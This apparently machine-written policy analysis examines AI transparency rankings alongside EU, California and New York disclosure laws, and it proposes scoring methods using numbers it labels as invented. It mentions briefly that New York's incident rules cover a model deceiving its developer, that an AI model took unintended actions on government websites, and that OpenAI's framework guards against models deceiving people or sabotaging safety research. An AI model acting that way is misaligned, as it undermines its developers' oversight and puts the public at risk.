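A statistical test is also possible for at least one fact, the computing power used to train a model. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,700 AI models going back to the 1950s. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* uses it to show whether the developer reported each figure or Epoch AI had to estimate it. This record has most of what a fair test needs, because somebody other than the rankers maintains it, it begins long before 2023, and it includes developers that no index has scored.

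A researcher could calculate the share of models with reported figures, before and after October 2023, for ranked and unranked developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the results were these:

| | Before the first index | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked developers | 60% | 30% | −30 points |
| Unranked developers | 50% | 10% | −40 points |

The estimated effect of the ranking would be −30 − (−40) = +10 points. Ranked developers would have become more secretive, but the ranking would have slowed the decline. This is realistic, since the Stanford team wrote in 2024 that transparency among AI developers had been declining for several years. Flat or falling scores therefore aren't enough to show that the rankings failed.

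The test could make the ranking look less effective than it was if the largest companies were becoming secretive faster than the others for commercial reasons. The Stanford team chose prominent companies, and Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing power. The researcher would have to compare developers of similar size, and there may not be enough unranked ones. Computing power is also only one of the hundred facts in the ranking, and among the hardest to get companies to disclose.

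Present evidence suggests that the Stanford index prompted a lot of real disclosure in 2024, mostly from developers that sell to businesses, and a smaller amount since. The evidence does not show that it made the largest developers more open, and nobody knows whether they would have become even less open without it. The evidence for the AI Safety Index is weaker still, because its publisher has not separated what companies disclosed in answer to its survey from what they would have published anyway. Both publishers could provide much better evidence with little extra work by recording when each new disclosure appeared and the company's stated reason for making it.

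## Using rankings alongside disclosure laws

The EU, California and New York now have laws that make AI developers disclose some of the information that the rankings score. These laws may raise scores, and compilers have to decide how to score documents that companies are legally required to publish. Aid donors have been subject to both rankings and official commitments for much longer.

### Aid commitments and the Aid Transparency Index

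Publish What You Fund scored aid donors on openness they had already promised, most fully at Busan in 2011, so a minister could dispute the charity's measurements but hardly object to the goal.

The charity's standards also informed new commitments. Britain and Sweden introduced aid transparency guarantees in 2010, promising to publish detailed information about their aid. The charity had not yet published any rankings, so the guarantees reflect its campaigning rather than fear of a low score. In 2016, five years after the rankings began, the US Congress passed the Foreign Aid Transparency and Accountability Act, which requires agencies to publish information about their aid programmes on a public website and update it every quarter.

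The British government later made the ranking a target, promising in its 2015 aid strategy that every department spending aid would be rated "good" or "very good" within five years. This gave departments with little interest in aid a reason to care about their score, but it also meant they could stop improving once they were rated "good".

The State Department's low index score in 2026 suggests that the American law has not kept the department transparent. The act imposes no fines, so its effect depends on members of Congress noticing poor disclosure and objecting. They can at least use the index to compare the department with other donors.

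### What AI developers must now disclose

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which are roughly what the Stanford team calls foundation models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. The documentation goes only to regulators and to companies that build products on the model. An annex to the Act requires the documentation to cover the computing power and energy used in training, so regulators can demand figures that most developers refuse to give the Stanford team.

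Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Most follow the Code of Practice, published in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter sends its safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The company must publish a summary of these documents only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

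The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes discussions with providers as the Office's "first tool of choice". Outsiders may never learn what a provider changed as a result of these discussions.

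California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and both put their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature rewrote its law to match California's. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the two states' required safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

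The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the rewritten law, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including risk thresholds, the use of outside assessors and the protection of model weights. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new model, giving seven basic facts, such as the release date and supported languages, and summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from these documents, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

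Other information goes only to the state. In New York, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and a large developer must also summarise for the state, normally every three months, any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. New York exempts these reports from its freedom-of-information law, and from 2028 it will publish only anonymous, combined information about incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to McGuireWoods (2025). It will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

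| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enforceable from** | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Must be public** | Summary of training content | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model; state's list of registered large developers |
| **Goes to regulators, not the public** | Technical documentation (partly shared with business customers); full frameworks and model reports under the Code | Critical incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Critical incidents; summaries of risks from internal use |
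| **Maximum penalty** | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The American penalties are small for the companies concerned. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion earns $1 million in about 26 minutes, while 3% of its revenue would be $600 million. New York is still hiring the people who will enforce its law. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the oversight office's first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Developers have been able to register since 10 November, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

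The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. In New York it mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The unintended actions on government websites that Anthropic described in October probably fall outside it, so the public learned about them only because the company chose to disclose them.

### Effects of the laws so far

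Wan and colleagues doubt that the EU's Code explains its signatories' 11.2-point lead in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, and the individual scores give another reason for doubt. The eight signatories, including xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, averaged 45.0, while the other five companies averaged 33.8. Without IBM, the signatories' average falls to 37.9 and the gap to about four points. In addition, most of the original gap came from downstream disclosures, such as rules for users, rather than disclosures about training data or computing power.

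Whether a company signed the Code is a poor guide to how much it publishes about safety. Meta refused to sign, citing "legal uncertainties", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*, but it was one of five companies that published or updated fuller safety frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. Mistral signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, but it came last in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, and the Future of Life Institute still had to ask it to publish a full framework. Mistral may have given the AI Office documents that it hasn't published. A ranking that awarded points for signing would therefore have given points to Mistral and not to Meta, although Meta had disclosed more to the public.

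The fuller frameworks are the best evidence that the laws have changed what developers publish. All five companies with fuller frameworks are American, and the three Chinese developers in the index have published no framework, as one would expect if American law had made the difference. But the five had published frameworks before California passed its law, so some of the difference predates it.

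### Whether the laws make rankings redundant

There is a reasonable case that disclosure laws make rankings of AI developers unnecessary. A regulator that can fine a company has more power than a charity that can only embarrass it. The law also applies to companies that ignore questionnaires. The AI Office can examine a model directly, while the Stanford team mostly has to trust what companies tell it. If large developers all publish frameworks on the same ten topics, journalists and customers can compare them without a score. Companies could then use the weeks they now spend on transparency reports to improve the documents the law requires.

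The main problem with this argument is that the American laws specify which subjects a document must cover but not how good it must be. New York requires a developer to describe how it defines its thresholds, but the thresholds need not be measurable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, notes that the bill sets no particular standard for the disclosures. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* observes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. Legislators had a reason not to set detailed standards. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But someone then has to judge how good the documents are. New York's office must publish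 a list of registered developers and an annual report on incidents, but it has no duty to compare frameworks.

The threat of penalties can also make the documents vaguer. New York can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework, so a cautious lawyer would recommend vague thresholds, which are much harder for the attorney general to enforce than specific ones.

A dispute in California shows how ambiguous wording in a developer's safety framework can make an alleged violation harder to prove. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the state's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had reached the "high risk" level for cybersecurity, for which OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear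 to have put them in place. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

A ranking that withholds points for ambiguous wording encourages companies to write clearly when their lawyers would prefer ambiguity. Such a ranking could have flagged the unclear passage when OpenAI published it, long before a model reached the threshold. The incentive may be weak, since a few points matter less than a lawsuit, but regulators have no obvious way to create it themselves while the law sets no standard for clarity.

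Rankings can also cover what the laws leave out. Neither state requires developers to publish what they pay data workers or how much energy they use. The two laws probably don't apply to many of the companies the Stanford team scores. AI21 Labs, for example, reported in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ calculations to train its model, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Neither state requires developers to publish this figure, and most keep it secret, so outsiders often can't check whether a model is covered.

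Laws can also change quickly. New York's legislature repealed and replaced the first version of the RAISE Act before it took effect. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among American states on published safety frameworks, but notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. If legislators weaken a requirement, ranking compilers can keep their indicators so that readers can see which companies stop publishing.

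Rankings may add most to disclosure laws by making public the information that companies give only to regulators. A provider that must document its computing power and energy use for the AI Office can no longer tell the Stanford team, as some companies have, that it never collected the facts. A ranking's compiler could ask each company to publish redacted copies of the documents it has already written for regulators. This would take far less work than a new report, and a company that refused would be deliberately keeping the information from the public. The compiler would still have to trust the published version, because it couldn't see the original.

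For now, the case for keeping the rankings is stronger, provided they score what the legally required documents contain. If regulators began to publish graded comparisons of the frameworks, there would be much less reason to rank the companies the laws cover.

### Avoiding points for bare compliance

A ranking built around legal duties could easily make things worse. If it gave a point for each of the seven basic items in New York's transparency report, a company could earn all seven with half a page containing its web address, a contact form, the model's release date and a few similar facts. It could then advertise full marks for transparency when it had only obeyed the law. Britain's promise to reach "good" carried the same risk, because a department that had met the target had no further reason to improve.

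A ranking can account for disclosure laws by giving a little credit for covering a required topic and much more for specific information about it. For each of the ten framework topics, a compiler could give one point for addressing the topic and four more for details that an outsider could check, such as the name of a test and the result that would stop a release. This is better than dropping every legally required item, which would be simple but unfair to developers that the law does not cover, because a small company that voluntarily published a detailed framework would get no credit for it.

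Here are three invented developers, the first two covered by the law and the third not:

| Developer | Topics addressed | Topics with checkable details | Score for compliance alone | Score with points for detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 out of 10 (100%) | 10 out of 50 (20%) |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 out of 10 (100%) | 50 out of 50 (100%) |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 out of 10 (60%) | 30 out of 50 (60%) |

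If the compiler counted only compliance, the vague developer A would tie with B and beat C, although C discloses more. If the compiler gave points for detail, A would come last. The compiler could still show in a separate column whether each document covers the topics the law lists. It should not call this column "compliance", because only a court can decide whether a company has broken the law.

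Legal requirements also create new information to score. New York's rules on redactions let ranking compilers check how much each company has removed and whether its explanations are specific or generic. The 30-day rule on changes to frameworks will make it easier to notice when a company weakens a promise and to judge its stated reasons.

The indicators will need updating as the laws become stricter. According to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026), Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires independent third-party audits of developers' safety practices, and no other American jurisdiction requires them. Once audits are compulsory, an indicator for whether a company has been audited will no longer distinguish between the companies it covers. The compiler could instead check whether each company published the auditor's findings, including the unfavourable ones.
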